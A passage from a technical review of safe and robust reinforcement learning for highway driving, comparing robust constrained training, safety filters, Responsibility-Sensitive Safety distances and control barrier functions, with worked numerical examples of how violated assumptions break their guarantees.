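TCRL clearly did better than the rival method with the ball under drifting errors, but the differences with the car were small. The rival had lower costs under the max-cost attack in all four tasks. That attack also hurt TCRL more than the drifting errors did, although Xu and colleagues call the drifting errors the worst case. How well a constraint on the worst disturbance works depends on how accurately the network estimates that disturbance.

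In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) require a policy to stay within a limit even under the worst-case change in dynamics. They first show why a common method for constrained learning can fail. This method penalizes the learner for each unit of violation and raises the penalty until the limit holds.

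In their counterexample, one state earns reward and another counts towards a safety quota. A single action leads from the first state to the second with a probability between 25% and 75%. The adversary picks 75% when judging the reward and 25% when judging the quota. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a quota of 0.1, the best policy takes this action 42% of the time and secures a return of 1.73. No price leads to that policy. At a price below about 2.45 per unit, the learner does best by ignoring the quota, and above it by taking the action every time. (The paper works the example with a quota of 1, which no policy could meet, but the argument holds for 0.1.)

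At each step, the RRPO algorithm estimates the worst-case return and the worst-case value of each constraint, and uses these estimates instead of Lagrange multipliers to choose what to improve. If a constraint is violated by more than a tolerance $\delta$, the next update improves only that constraint. If all constraints hold but the return has fallen below the best so far, the update improves the return. Otherwise, the algorithm stores the policy and raises its target for the return.

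After $T$ steps, both the possible violation and the expected loss of return are of order $1/\sqrt{T} + c$, where $c$ is the largest distance between any two transition models in the uncertainty set. More training shrinks the $1/\sqrt{T}$ term toward zero but doesn't reduce $c$. A set that ran from dry asphalt to ice would have a large $c$, so the guarantee would be weak when grip varies widely, which is when a driver needs it most. The proof also covers only finitely many states. In the tests, RRPO found a longer but safer path across a slippery grid and kept a toy car closer to its speed limit when gravity was 20% stronger than in training.

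A limit on expected cost also permits individual crashes. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per drive, then without discounting, one drive in a hundred may end in a collision. Discounting loosens the limit further. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$ and one decision a second, a collision after one minute counts as $0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$, so the same limit would allow such collisions in more than a fifth of drives.

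### Holding the adversary back

Average and worst-case training are the two ends of a scale, and distributionally robust training lies between them. The adversary may change how often each world occurs, but it pays for departing from the training frequencies $p$. If it chooses the frequencies $q$ and pays $\lambda$ per unit of divergence (measured with natural logarithms), the policy's score is

$$\min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[G] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-G/\lambda}\big].$$

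The right-hand side can be computed from the returns of ordinary training drives, with bad returns weighted more heavily, so it needs no adversary network. The scores for the two gaps behind the truck, with ice in 1% of drives, are as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Short gap | Long gap | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large (plain average) | 16.88 | 15.98 | Short |
| 4 | 16.30 | 15.97 | Short |
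| 2 | 13.77 | 15.97 | Long |
| Near zero (worst case) | 5 | 14 | Long |

For the short gap, the adversary raises the frequency of ice from 1% to 17% at $\lambda = 4$ and to 80% at $\lambda = 2$. The designer can choose the degree of caution by setting $\lambda$, but the right value cannot be determined from the training data. Changing the frequencies cannot add a world that never occurred in training, so if training contained no ice, the policy would follow closely at every $\lambda$.

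Other methods restrain an adversary that alters observations or actions directly. The policy learns nothing from an attack that makes a crash unavoidable, because every action then ends equally badly. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes attacks that leave some reward attainable. For instance, one could require the adversary to preserve half the difference between the best reward attainable without a disturbance and the best attainable under the strongest one. If those rewards were 15 and 3, the adversary would have to choose a disturbance under which the policy could still earn 9.

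Driving studies have restrained adversaries in cruder ways, with some success. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer rewarded their adversary for using less than its full strength, and Wei and colleagues limited how often theirs could falsify an observation. Real faults are not limited in these ways, and a policy that has only met survivable disturbances has had little practice in making a crash less severe when it can no longer avoid one.

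The table sets the four routes against the sources of uncertainty.

| Route | False observations | Faulty execution | Changed physics | Other drivers | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised self-play | Noise and missing data in Gigaflow; none in Sisask and colleagues | Varied steering and throttle response | Varied vehicles, no ice | Many styles, shared conventions | Best average |
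| Uncertainty estimates | Only if they look unfamiliar | Only if the motion looks unfamiliar | Only if the motion looks unfamiliar | Variation met in training, some new behaviour | Caution when in doubt |
| Robust constraints | TCRL | RRPO, if the set includes it | RRPO, within a tolerance | RRPO in principle, untested | Limited expected cost in the worst case |
| Restrained adversaries | Wei and colleagues | Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer | Reweighting of worlds met in training | Reweighting of drivers met in training | Between average and worst case |

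## Can a filter on the policy's actions guarantee safety?

A safety filter can guarantee that the ego vehicle will not cause certain kinds of collision, provided that the vehicle always has a proven safe manoeuvre available and other road users stay within stated limits. The policy can be any neural network, since the proof concerns only the filter. The mask in RRL-SG does not keep such a manoeuvre available, so it may prevent many crashes but cannot rule them out. Filters that come closer to a proof usually slow the vehicle down, and some bring it to a standstill.

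### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose that behind the truck, the policy would move left with probability 0.7, keep going with probability 0.2 and brake with probability 0.1, but a car alongside makes moving left unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways a filter can intervene.

*Masking* removes the unsafe action before the policy chooses, and scales up the others:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

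Here $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 if the filter has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The car now keeps going with probability 0.67 and brakes with probability 0.33.

*Replacement* substitutes another action when the policy chooses an unsafe one. With braking as the substitute, the car keeps going with probability 0.2 and brakes with probability 0.8, so it drives much more cautiously than with the mask. The substitute can also be drawn at random from the safe actions.

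*Projection* replaces the policy's chosen action with the closest safe one, which suits continuous commands. If the policy chooses to accelerate at 1 m/s² and only braking at 0.5 m/s² or harder is safe, the car brakes at 0.5 m/s². With a list of manoeuvres, there may be no sensible way to measure closeness. For example, it is hard to say whether braking or continuing as before is closer to moving left.

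Krasowski and colleagues tried all three on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and none of them broke the safety rules. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, and penalizing the policy slightly whenever the filter intervened helped it learn. Neither task has other road users, so the ranking may not hold in traffic.

A proof of safety needs the same condition in each case, which is that some safe action must remain in every state the filter lets the car reach. Looking one second ahead is not enough. Suppose the ego vehicle is 34 m behind the truck and 10 m/s faster, with both neighbouring lanes full. If it keeps going for one second, the gap shrinks to 24 m and nothing has happened yet. But braking at 2.00 m/s² takes 25 m, so every action now ends in a crash. The filter must therefore verify an action only if every state $s'$ that might follow is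 safe and also has at least one verified action:

$$\varphi(s,a) = 1 \quad\text{only if}\quad s' \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ and }\ \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s') \neq \emptyset \quad\text{for every possible } s'$$

If an action is verified only when every possible outcome leaves the car another verified action, then by induction a car that starts with a verified action never runs out of them. This is difficult to verify on a road, because the check has to cover whatever the other drivers might do.

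### The RSS distance and the duty to brake

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) supplies a permanent way out for a car that follows another. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turned it into formulas. For two cars in one lane, the smallest safe distance is

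$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- $\rho$ is the response time of the rear car,
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the hardest it might accelerate during that time,
- $b_{\min}$ is the braking it will then apply at the least,
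- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking to expect from the front car,
- $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative result with zero.

The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and that the rear car then brakes only moderately. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

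*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of 0.3 s for response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, and 4 m/s² and 8 m/s² for braking by the rear and front cars respectively. With these values, an ego vehicle at 30 m/s must stay at least 70 m behind a car at the same speed and 101 m behind the truck at 20 m/s.

Defining a safe distance does not by itself prevent a crash, because the car can still close the gap and hit the truck. RSS therefore adds a *proper response*. Once the distance is no longer safe, the rear car has the response time $\rho$ to react. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe.

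Together, the safe distance and the proper response give a proof by induction over time that the cars do not collide. The proof starts at a moment when the distance is safe. If it stays safe, the cars do not collide, since they cannot touch without first being too close. If it becomes unsafe, the gap at that moment still equals $d_{\min}$, which is just enough for the proper response to work even in the bad case above. The rear car therefore either regains a safe distance or stops without contact, and it does not set off again until the distance is safe. The argument then repeats from that moment.

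The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ and never reverses. A higher $b_{\max}$ makes the car behind overly cautious, because it has to keep a longer distance. With an unlimited $b_{\max}$, the formula treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the required distance in the example grows from 70 m to 126 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values like $b_{\max}$, because these values determine what each driver may expect of the others.

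The proof establishes that the ego vehicle will not hit the car in front, but it could still be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the vehicles around it close in, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* a crash, and assigns blame for other crashes to whoever broke the rules. Krasowski and colleagues call this weaker property legal safety. RSS also requires a car to evade somebody else's mistake if it can do so without causing another accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions on a multi-lane road if every car gave the proper response, both forwards and sideways.

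Hasuo points out two practical gaps. Each traffic situation needs its own rule and proof, and there are a huge number of situations. The existing proofs are also done with pen and paper, and no computer has checked them, so they may contain errors, especially for complicated scenes.

### Does the proof cover the mask in RRL-SG?

He and colleagues build their mask on a later version of the RSS distance that takes comfort into account. The rear car eases into its braking, changing its acceleration at a fixed rate $j$ (the jerk) until it reaches $b_{\min}$ after a time $T$:

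$$D = v_r T + \tfrac{1}{2}a_r T^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}\,jT^3 + \frac{\left(v_r + a_r T - \tfrac{1}{2}jT^2\right)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

Here $a_r$ is the rear car's acceleration at the start. The formula has no separate response time, so it assumes the rear car begins to react at once. The mask compares the measured gaps with this distance and applies four rules.

| Gap that is too short | Action the mask blocks |
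| --- | --- |
| To the car ahead in the same lane | Accelerate |
| To the car behind in the same lane | Decelerate |
| To the car ahead or behind in the left lane | Move left |
| To the car ahead or behind in the right lane | Move right |

For the two lane changes, He and colleagues multiply the distance by a factor greater than 1. They do this because the plain formula would be right only if the car could jump sideways in an instant, and in reality the gap may shrink during the manoeuvre. (In the published algorithm, the last rule compares the gap to the car behind on the right with the limit for the car behind on the *left*, presumably a misprint.)

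According to Hasuo, the RSS proof applies only if, at every moment, either the safe distance holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the distance still held. The mask's first rule does not meet this condition. When the gap ahead is too short, the rule blocks acceleration but allows every other action, including "keep going". A policy that always chose "keep going" would approach the truck at 10 m/s and hit it without the mask intervening, so braking in time depends on the policy having learned to do so.

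The second rule contradicts RSS. Suppose the truck ahead is too close, another car is too close behind, and both neighbouring lanes are full. The mask blocks accelerating, braking and both lane changes, which leaves only "keep going". RSS requires the ego vehicle to brake here, and makes the car behind responsible for its own distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave the front car no duty to make room for a fast follower, so that each car answers only for the space ahead. It can then work out a separate acceleration limit for each other vehicle and obey the strictest. If it also had a duty towards the car behind, it might have to accelerate for that car and brake for the one in front, and the proof would no longer work.

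Such a squeeze could happen often. Under the basic RSS formula, with braking of 4 m/s², a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of 1.47 m/s², a follower at the same speed is too close if it is less than 77 m behind. On a busy road, there is nearly always a vehicle within that distance. The RRL-SG tests may have rarely produced the squeeze, because even in their dense traffic a new vehicle entered the road only about every four seconds.

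The strength of the brakes is a further problem. The policy has one braking action, at 2.00 m/s². If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the ego vehicle may still accelerate at 1.47 m/s² in that time, and the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the basic formula gives

$$15 + 0.2 + \frac{30.7^2}{2 \times 2} - \frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 195 \text{ m}.$$

This is 6.5 seconds of travel. Half a second is also optimistic for a policy that decides once a second, because the gap may become unsafe just after a decision. With a full second, the distance is 222 m.

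He and colleagues do not give the mask's braking and jerk values in their main text. If the mask used a braking value of 4 m/s², it would allow a 77 m gap, which is too short for the policy's own braking. If the car ahead then made an emergency stop, the ego vehicle, braking at 2.00 m/s², would hit it at about 22 m/s (79 km/h).

The lane-change rules do not restore the proof either. RSS has a separate formula for sideways distance, which assumes that both cars drift towards each other before they react, but the mask has no equivalent. A car two lanes to the left of the ego vehicle could move into the lane between them at the same time as the ego vehicle does. The policy's input would not include that car, because it covers only the ego vehicle's own lane and the two beside it.

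The paper's conclusion, which defers theoretical guarantees, is more accurate than the abstract's reference to guaranteed collision safety. The filter could be repaired, but it would have to block everything except braking once the gap ahead is unsafe, drop the rule about the car behind, and use a braking rate that the car really applies. Hasuo describes a design of this kind, the *simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller drives while the car keeps a safe distance, and a simple one takes over and brakes when the gap is about to become unsafe. The safety proof for following another car then holds whatever the network does, but the network has no such protection in situations for which nobody has yet written a rule.

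### A mask that sometimes forces braking

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem with MoE-RM-SRL, a newer highway system. The system's filter checks the gaps to the cars ahead and behind, both in the ego vehicle's lane and in a neighbouring one. It classes each of these four gaps as safe or unsafe, and a table lists the permitted actions for each of the 16 combinations. If the gap ahead is unsafe and the one behind is safe, the car must slow down, or change lanes if there is room, a rule that RRL-SG lacks.

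But when the gaps ahead and behind are both unsafe and there is no room to change lanes, the table permits only "keep speed". Yan and colleagues label this action safe, though nothing shows that it is. If the car ahead is braking, keeping speed leads to a collision.

The system has eleven networks, called experts. One chooses among all four actions (faster, slower, keep speed, change lane), four choose among three actions, and six choose among two. If the filter rejects the first network's choice, a network that chooses among only the remaining three actions takes over. If the filter rejects that choice too, a third network chooses between the other two. Each network therefore learns only about the actions available to it.

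Yan and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator and read the exact position and speed of every vehicle from it, so the tests contained no sensing errors. Speeds were low for a highway, with surrounding traffic starting at 5 to 6 m/s and the ego vehicle limited to 10 m/s. In the adversarial tests, cars in the next lane could suddenly force their way across when the ego vehicle came near.

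| Method | Collisions, two lanes | Collisions, two lanes, adversarial | Exits taken successfully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain learning, no filter | 91.4% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Simple filter | 0% | 62.0% | 42.3% |
| Simple filter with better handling of lanes | 0% | 12.5% | 50.2% |
| MoE-RM-SRL | 0% | 7.1% | 80.2% |

In ordinary traffic, even the simple filter removed every collision from a policy that otherwise crashed on nine drives out of ten. This is strong evidence that filters help, although such a poor policy left a lot of room for improvement. Forced lane changes undid much of the benefit. The greatest improvement there came from the handling of lanes, such as treating a car near the lane line as relevant to both lanes, rather than from the eleven networks.

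On a multi-lane road, MoE-RM-SRL had no collisions in ordinary traffic but collided in 13.4% of adversarial drives. Under RSS, many of these crashes would probably be the other driver's fault, but Yan and colleagues do not report how many. A lack of collisions during training is also weak evidence of later safety. In adversarial two-lane traffic, the system had no collisions during training, but once trained it crashed in 7.1% of its test drives.

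### Computing where other cars could be

A stricter kind of filter considers every movement that other vehicles might make. In 2020, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used this approach, called set-based prediction, to mask lane changes. Suppose a car in the left lane is travelling at 25 m/s and could do anything between braking at 8 m/s² and accelerating at 3 m/s². It will be 21 to 26.5 m beyond its present position after one second, 34 to 56 m after two, and 39 to 88.5 m after three. The ego vehicle must keep clear of the whole range at each moment.

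Such a filter also keeps a fallback manoeuvre, such as dropping back into the original lane and braking. It permits an action only if the car could carry out the action, then the fallback, and end in a state where it can remain safe, all without entering any range another car might occupy. A second later, it looks for a new action with a new fallback. If it finds none, the car carries out the old fallback, which the filter has already verified. The design therefore includes the condition that a safe action must always remain. The filter would have to check "keep going" like any other action, whereas the RRL-SG mask always allows it.

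The ranges grow with the square of the time, so a long manoeuvre in dense traffic may have no verified option even when every human driver would go ahead. A suitable end state is also hard to define among moving vehicles. One family of filters searches for a plan at every step and follows the previous plan if the search fails. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee for these filters when obstacles move.

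### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a quantity $h$ that is zero or more as long as the car is safe. The filter lets $h$ fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

If this always holds and $h$ starts above zero, $h$ never becomes negative. For an ego vehicle behind a truck that holds its speed, $h$ can be the gap $D$ minus the gap needed to slow to the truck's speed. With closing speed $w$ and braking of 2.00 m/s², this is $h = D - w^2/4$. Its rate of change is $-w - wa/2$, where $a$ is the ego vehicle's acceleration. For $w = 10$ m/s and $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the condition becomes $a \le 0.1h - 2$.

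| Gap | $h$ | What the filter permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | 35 | Accelerating at up to 1.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 | Holding speed |
| 35 m | 10 | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | 0 | Braking at 2 m/s² |

The restriction tightens gradually, whereas the RSS duty to brake begins all at once. Projection works well with this gradual restriction. If the policy chooses to hold its speed at a gap of 35 m, the filter changes the command to only 1 m/s² of braking. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so a safe action is available as long as the truck holds its speed.

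This example is unusually simple. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable $h$ is hard to find, particularly when obstacles move. Many designers use the distance to each vehicle as $h$. Acceleration directly affects only the second derivative of distance, so they need a "high-order" version of the condition that includes this derivative.

### What the caution costs

Barrier functions can be so cautious that the car stops driving. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this at simulated junctions without traffic lights. Their framework, RUDC, combines a policy that concentrates on the worst quarter of predicted returns with a barrier filter whose strictness varies. The filter assumes other vehicles keep their present velocity. The table shows the version of RUDC with the fewest violations (collisions or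 breaches of traffic rules). A drive counts as frozen if the car ran out of time because it hardly moved.

| Controller | Violations | Frozen | Successful | Average speed | Violations, dense left turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, no filter | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% | 8.5 m/s | 35.3% |
| RUDC without its filter | 10.1% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 7.8 m/s | 15.5% |
| Fixed barrier filter | 4.6% | 86.2% | 9.2% | 3.8 m/s | 3.4% |
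| RUDC | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% | 7.3 m/s | 7.9% |

The fixed filter left the car frozen in more than four out of five drives. This may be partly because the policy also trained with this filter, and a car that barely moves gets little experience crossing junctions. With the variable filter, the car had about as few violations in ordinary traffic and finished ten times as many drives. In the dense left turn, though, the fixed filter's violation rate was less than half of RUDC's.

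About two thirds of the improvement over SAC came from better learning. The cautious policy alone cut violations from 21.1% to 10.1%, and the filter then cut them to 4.5%. RUDC drove 14% slower than SAC on average, a modest loss for a nearly fivefold reduction in violations.

RUDC gains its freedom by loosening the barrier condition. The filter measures how uncertain the policy is, partly from disagreement among five networks, and adds a slack term $\delta$ to the condition. In its simplest form, for one time step,

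$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\lambda)\,h_k - \delta.$$

The slack is positive whenever the uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, so most of the time the filter is looser than the standard condition. With a constant slack $\delta$, $h$ can fall as low as $-\delta/\lambda$, which is $-10\delta$ for the paper's $\lambda$ of 0.1. A negative $h$ means the car has entered its safety margin, which includes a buffer, so it hasn't necessarily hit anything. But the proof that $h$ stays above zero no longer applies. The slack also depends on the networks' uncertainty estimates, so a plausible false radar reading that doesn't raise them could loosen the filter when it should tighten.

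Even the fixed filter had violations in 4.6% of drives, so its guarantee did not hold in practice either. The guarantee assumes that other cars keep a constant velocity, which they do not do at a junction. The earlier requirement that some safe action always remain also fails at times, because no combination of acceleration and steering angle within the car's physical limits satisfies every condition at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this second problem breaks the guarantee and leave it to future work.

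MoE-RM-SRL had a different drawback in the ordinary exit test, where it had no collisions but missed one exit in five. The mask in RRL-SG appears to slow the car very little, since the car averaged 30.9 m/s in dense traffic, compared with 31.7 m/s for OARL, which has no filter. A mask that always allows the car to keep going slows it less than one that makes it brake.

A better fallback can shorten the required following distance without weakening the proof. The next table uses the basic RSS formula with both cars at 30 m/s and the other values from the 195 m example. The last column shows how many 5 m-long cars could pass per hour if they all kept exactly the required distance.

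| Braking the car is sure to apply | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m/s² | 195 m | 540 |
| 4 m/s² | 77 m | 1,320 |
| 6 m/s² | 38 m | 2,530 |

Adding emergency braking at 6 m/s² as a sixth action would therefore shorten the distance RRL-SG needs by four fifths. The policy would not have to use it in normal driving, because the proof requires only that the filter can use it. Hasuo also cites an extension of RSS that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which shortens the required distance further wherever there is room to swerve.

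## What happens to such a guarantee when several assumptions fail together?

A car that keeps more than the required distance can stay safe when an assumption is wrong, because the extra distance makes up for the error. If two assumptions are wrong, both errors use up the same extra distance, as the faulty radar and the worn brakes did in the truck example.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines which physical facts the RSS distance depends on. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work, but much of the paper is about the limits of RSS.

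### What the distance takes as given

Suppose the ego vehicle and the car ahead (the leader) both travel at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle responds within 0.5 s, might accelerate at 1.47 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The RSS formula then requires a gap of 37.7 m. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Taken as given | One way it could be false | Gap then needed |
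| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured gap | The radar reads 5 m too long | 42.7 m as measured |
| Own speed | 31 m/s | 43.4 m |
| Leader's speed | 28 m/s | 44.9 m |
| Response time | 1 s | 57.0 m |
| Own braking | Hot brakes deliver 5 m/s² | 53.4 m |
| Leader's braking | 9 m/s² | 43.9 m |
| Friction | Ice under the ego vehicle only, allowing 1 m/s² | 431 m |
| Slope | 5% downhill under the ego vehicle only | 44.7 m |
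| Curvature | A bend of 500 m radius under the ego vehicle only | 41.5 m |
| No unseen road user | The leader swerves and reveals a stopped car | 93.9 m to the stopped car |

The formula leaves out friction, slope and curvature, which limit how hard a car can brake. On a downhill road, gravity works against the brakes. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking.

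The required gap depends more on the ego vehicle's braking than on the leader's. Losing 1 m/s² of ego braking adds almost 16 m to the gap, while an extra 1 m/s² from the leader adds about 6 m. Koopman and colleagues point out that the ego vehicle's braking ability may be unknown, since it falls when the brakes overheat or a puddle splashes them. The leader's maximum braking is also uncertain, because better tyres, low tyre pressure or even a driver with a stronger leg can raise it. Some events violate the assumptions altogether. A leader that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it, and one on an icy hill may slide backwards.

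### A crash midway through braking

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula itself. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, so it misses a collision that happens while both are still moving. Such a collision can happen when the rear car has the better brakes.

Suppose the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² and follows a truck that can brake at only 5 m/s², with both travelling at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle would stop well short of the truck's stopping point, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the truck is already slowing during the ego vehicle's half-second response, so an ego vehicle right behind the truck would hit it at once.

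The gap is smallest at the moment when the two speeds are equal. In the notation used for the RSS distance, the correction amounts to

$$d = (v_r - v_f)\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\text{accel}} + b_{\max})\rho^2 + \frac{w^2}{2(b_{\min} - b_{\max})}, \qquad w = v_r - v_f + (a_{\text{accel}} + b_{\max})\rho.$$

The first two terms are the distance lost during the response time, and the last term is the distance lost from then until the speeds match. The closing speed at the end of the response time is $w$. In the example, $w$ is 3.2 m/s and the car needs 2.6 m. Koopman and colleagues apply the correction only if the rear car is faster after the response time and brakes better, and they then use the larger of the two distances.

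The shortfall is only a few metres, but the error shows that pen-and-paper proofs can miss mistakes. A derivation based on stopping distances had confirmed the original equation, and the researchers found the problem only when they modelled the manoeuvre on a computer. The correction does not affect the other examples here, in which the leader always has the stronger brakes.

### Two small errors and a wet road

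Suppose a designer has the ego vehicle keep a gap of 45 m instead of 37.7 m. This is enough if the leader is actually travelling at 28 m/s, which requires 44.9 m, or if it can brake at 9 m/s², which requires 43.9 m. If both are true, the ego vehicle needs 50.3 m, and in an emergency stop with a 45 m gap it would hit the leader at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

The two errors add 7.25 m and 6.25 m when each occurs alone, and 12.7 m when they occur together. The combined figure is slightly less than the sum, so the errors do not make each other worse here. The proof fails because the designer checked each error separately against the full margin of 7.3 m.

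Now suppose rain reduces braking by 30%. If it affects both cars, the ego vehicle brakes at 4.2 m/s² and the leader at 5.6 m/s² (or 6.3 m/s² if it has the stronger brakes). But two cars on the same road may not have the same grip. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a leader that brakes in a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. The last column therefore assumes that only the ego vehicle loses grip.

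| What else is wrong | Dry road | Wet, both cars lose 30% | Wet, only the ego vehicle loses 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 37.7 m | 47.3 m | 71.4 m |
| Leader is 2 m/s slower than measured | 44.9 m | 57.6 m | 78.6 m |
| Leader has stronger brakes | 43.9 m | 56.2 m | 77.6 m |
| Both | 50.3 m | 65.4 m | 84.1 m |

The 45 m gap is too short in every wet case, even if rain weakens both cars' braking equally and everything else is as assumed. When rain affects both cars, the other errors also increase the required gap by more than they would on a dry road. A leader that brakes gently travels farther before it stops, so an error in its speed matters more, and the misread speed adds 10.4 m instead of 7.25 m. In the worst case in the table, the ego vehicle would hit the leader at about 18 m/s (65 km/h).

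Of the three errors, the misread speed is observation uncertainty, the error about the leader's brakes is dynamics uncertainty, and the ego vehicle's loss of grip could count as dynamics or action uncertainty. The errors are also not independent. Rain that reduces grip can also degrade cameras and laser scanners, so multiplying the errors' separate probabilities would make the combination look rarer than it is.

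### When the filter and the policy read the same sensors

A safety filter is meant to catch the policy's mistakes, but it cannot catch a mistake caused by a wrong input that both use. In the dry-road example, the policy might keep its speed because a wrong estimate puts the leader's speed at 30 m/s, equal to the car's own. The filter uses the same estimate, calculates that a gap of 37.7 m is enough, and allows the action with 7.3 m to spare.

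Suppose the policy and the filter each fail in one situation in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail in one situation in a million. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a shared perception error, both fail in about one situation in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Improving the policy or the filter's formula would not help much, because nearly all the risk of both failing comes from the shared perception error.

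This matters for the RRL-SG tests under attack, where it is unclear whether the mask received the true or the falsified distances. He et al. use separate symbols for true and falsified states, and their algorithm gives the mask the true state. But the algorithm describes training, in which the car never drove on false observations. For the tests, they write that the agent receives the falsified state, and the mask is arguably part of the agent.

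If the mask received the true distances, the tests did not cover the shared-input problem. If it received the false ones, the absence of collisions is more impressive. How much more depends on the size of the errors, for which the main text gives no limit in metres.

Giving the filter a separate sensor would make shared failures rarer, but it would require extra hardware and cause false alarms when the sensors disagree. Fog or heavy rain could still affect both sensors. As cheaper options, Hasuo mentions using the perception network's confidence scores and looking for inconsistencies between different kinds of sensor data.

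### Larger margins

The simplest remedy is to assume the worst about everything at once. In the example, a constant gap of 84.1 m would cover both errors and the wet road. If every car kept this distance, about 1,210 cars could pass per lane per hour, compared with 2,530 at a gap of 37.7 m.

The safe gap between cars grows sharply when the designer allows for ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated this gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), under different assumptions about how hard each can brake. The gap is 40.5 m if the ego vehicle can brake at 0.6 g or harder and the leader at up to 1 g, where g is 9.81 m/s². If the ego vehicle is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 m with the same leader and 727 m with a leader that stops instantly. Other drivers would be unlikely to accept gaps this long in summer, when there is no ice.

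Some designers add a smaller margin for a particular kind of error. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) describes a strategy in which the automated car keeps an extra gap and prepares to brake moderately to compensate for human drivers' mistakes. This restricts the car less than planning for the worst case in every respect, but it covers only the mistakes that the designer expected.

### Small operating domains

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operational design domain into many small ones, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorways and another icy hills. Each has strict limits on factors such as braking and slope, and within those limits an engineer can prove that a given distance is safe. The car switches between domains as conditions change. If conditions fit none of them, it enters a defensive domain, where it tries to stay as safe as possible, usually by stopping.

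The proof then has two parts. Within a domain, safety follows from mechanics, provided the real conditions are inside the domain's limits. The uncertainty lies in whether the car has chosen the right domain. For collisions that the rules are meant to prevent, this gives

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \Pr(\text{conditions outside the chosen domain}).$$

The true risk would usually be much lower, because a wrong choice causes a crash only if something else also happens, such as an emergency stop by the leader.

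In the example, the car could keep a distance of 50.3 m on dry roads and 84.1 m on wet ones, instead of 84.1 m everywhere. It could choose a domain using weather reports, maps and context as well as its sensors. Koopman and colleagues suggest switching to a cautious domain before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if no ice is visible. They also suggest switching when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow it.

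Switching early matters because the proof for the new domain assumes a safe gap at the start. Suppose a car 45 m behind its leader drives onto a wet stretch where it needs a gap of 71.4 m. If it slows to 28 m/s while the leader stays at 30 m/s, it needs only 56.2 m, but opening that gap takes almost six seconds. If the leader makes an emergency stop during that time, the cars could crash. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching to future work.

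The method also needs a lot of engineering, because each domain requires its own limits and tests. The car must also be able to tell which domain applies, which may require occasional test braking. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024) notes that safety decisions tailored to the situation still rely on uncertain perception. If the camera that misjudges the car ahead also mistakes a wet road for a dry one, the shared-input problem also affects the choice of domain.

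### RSS with imperfect perception

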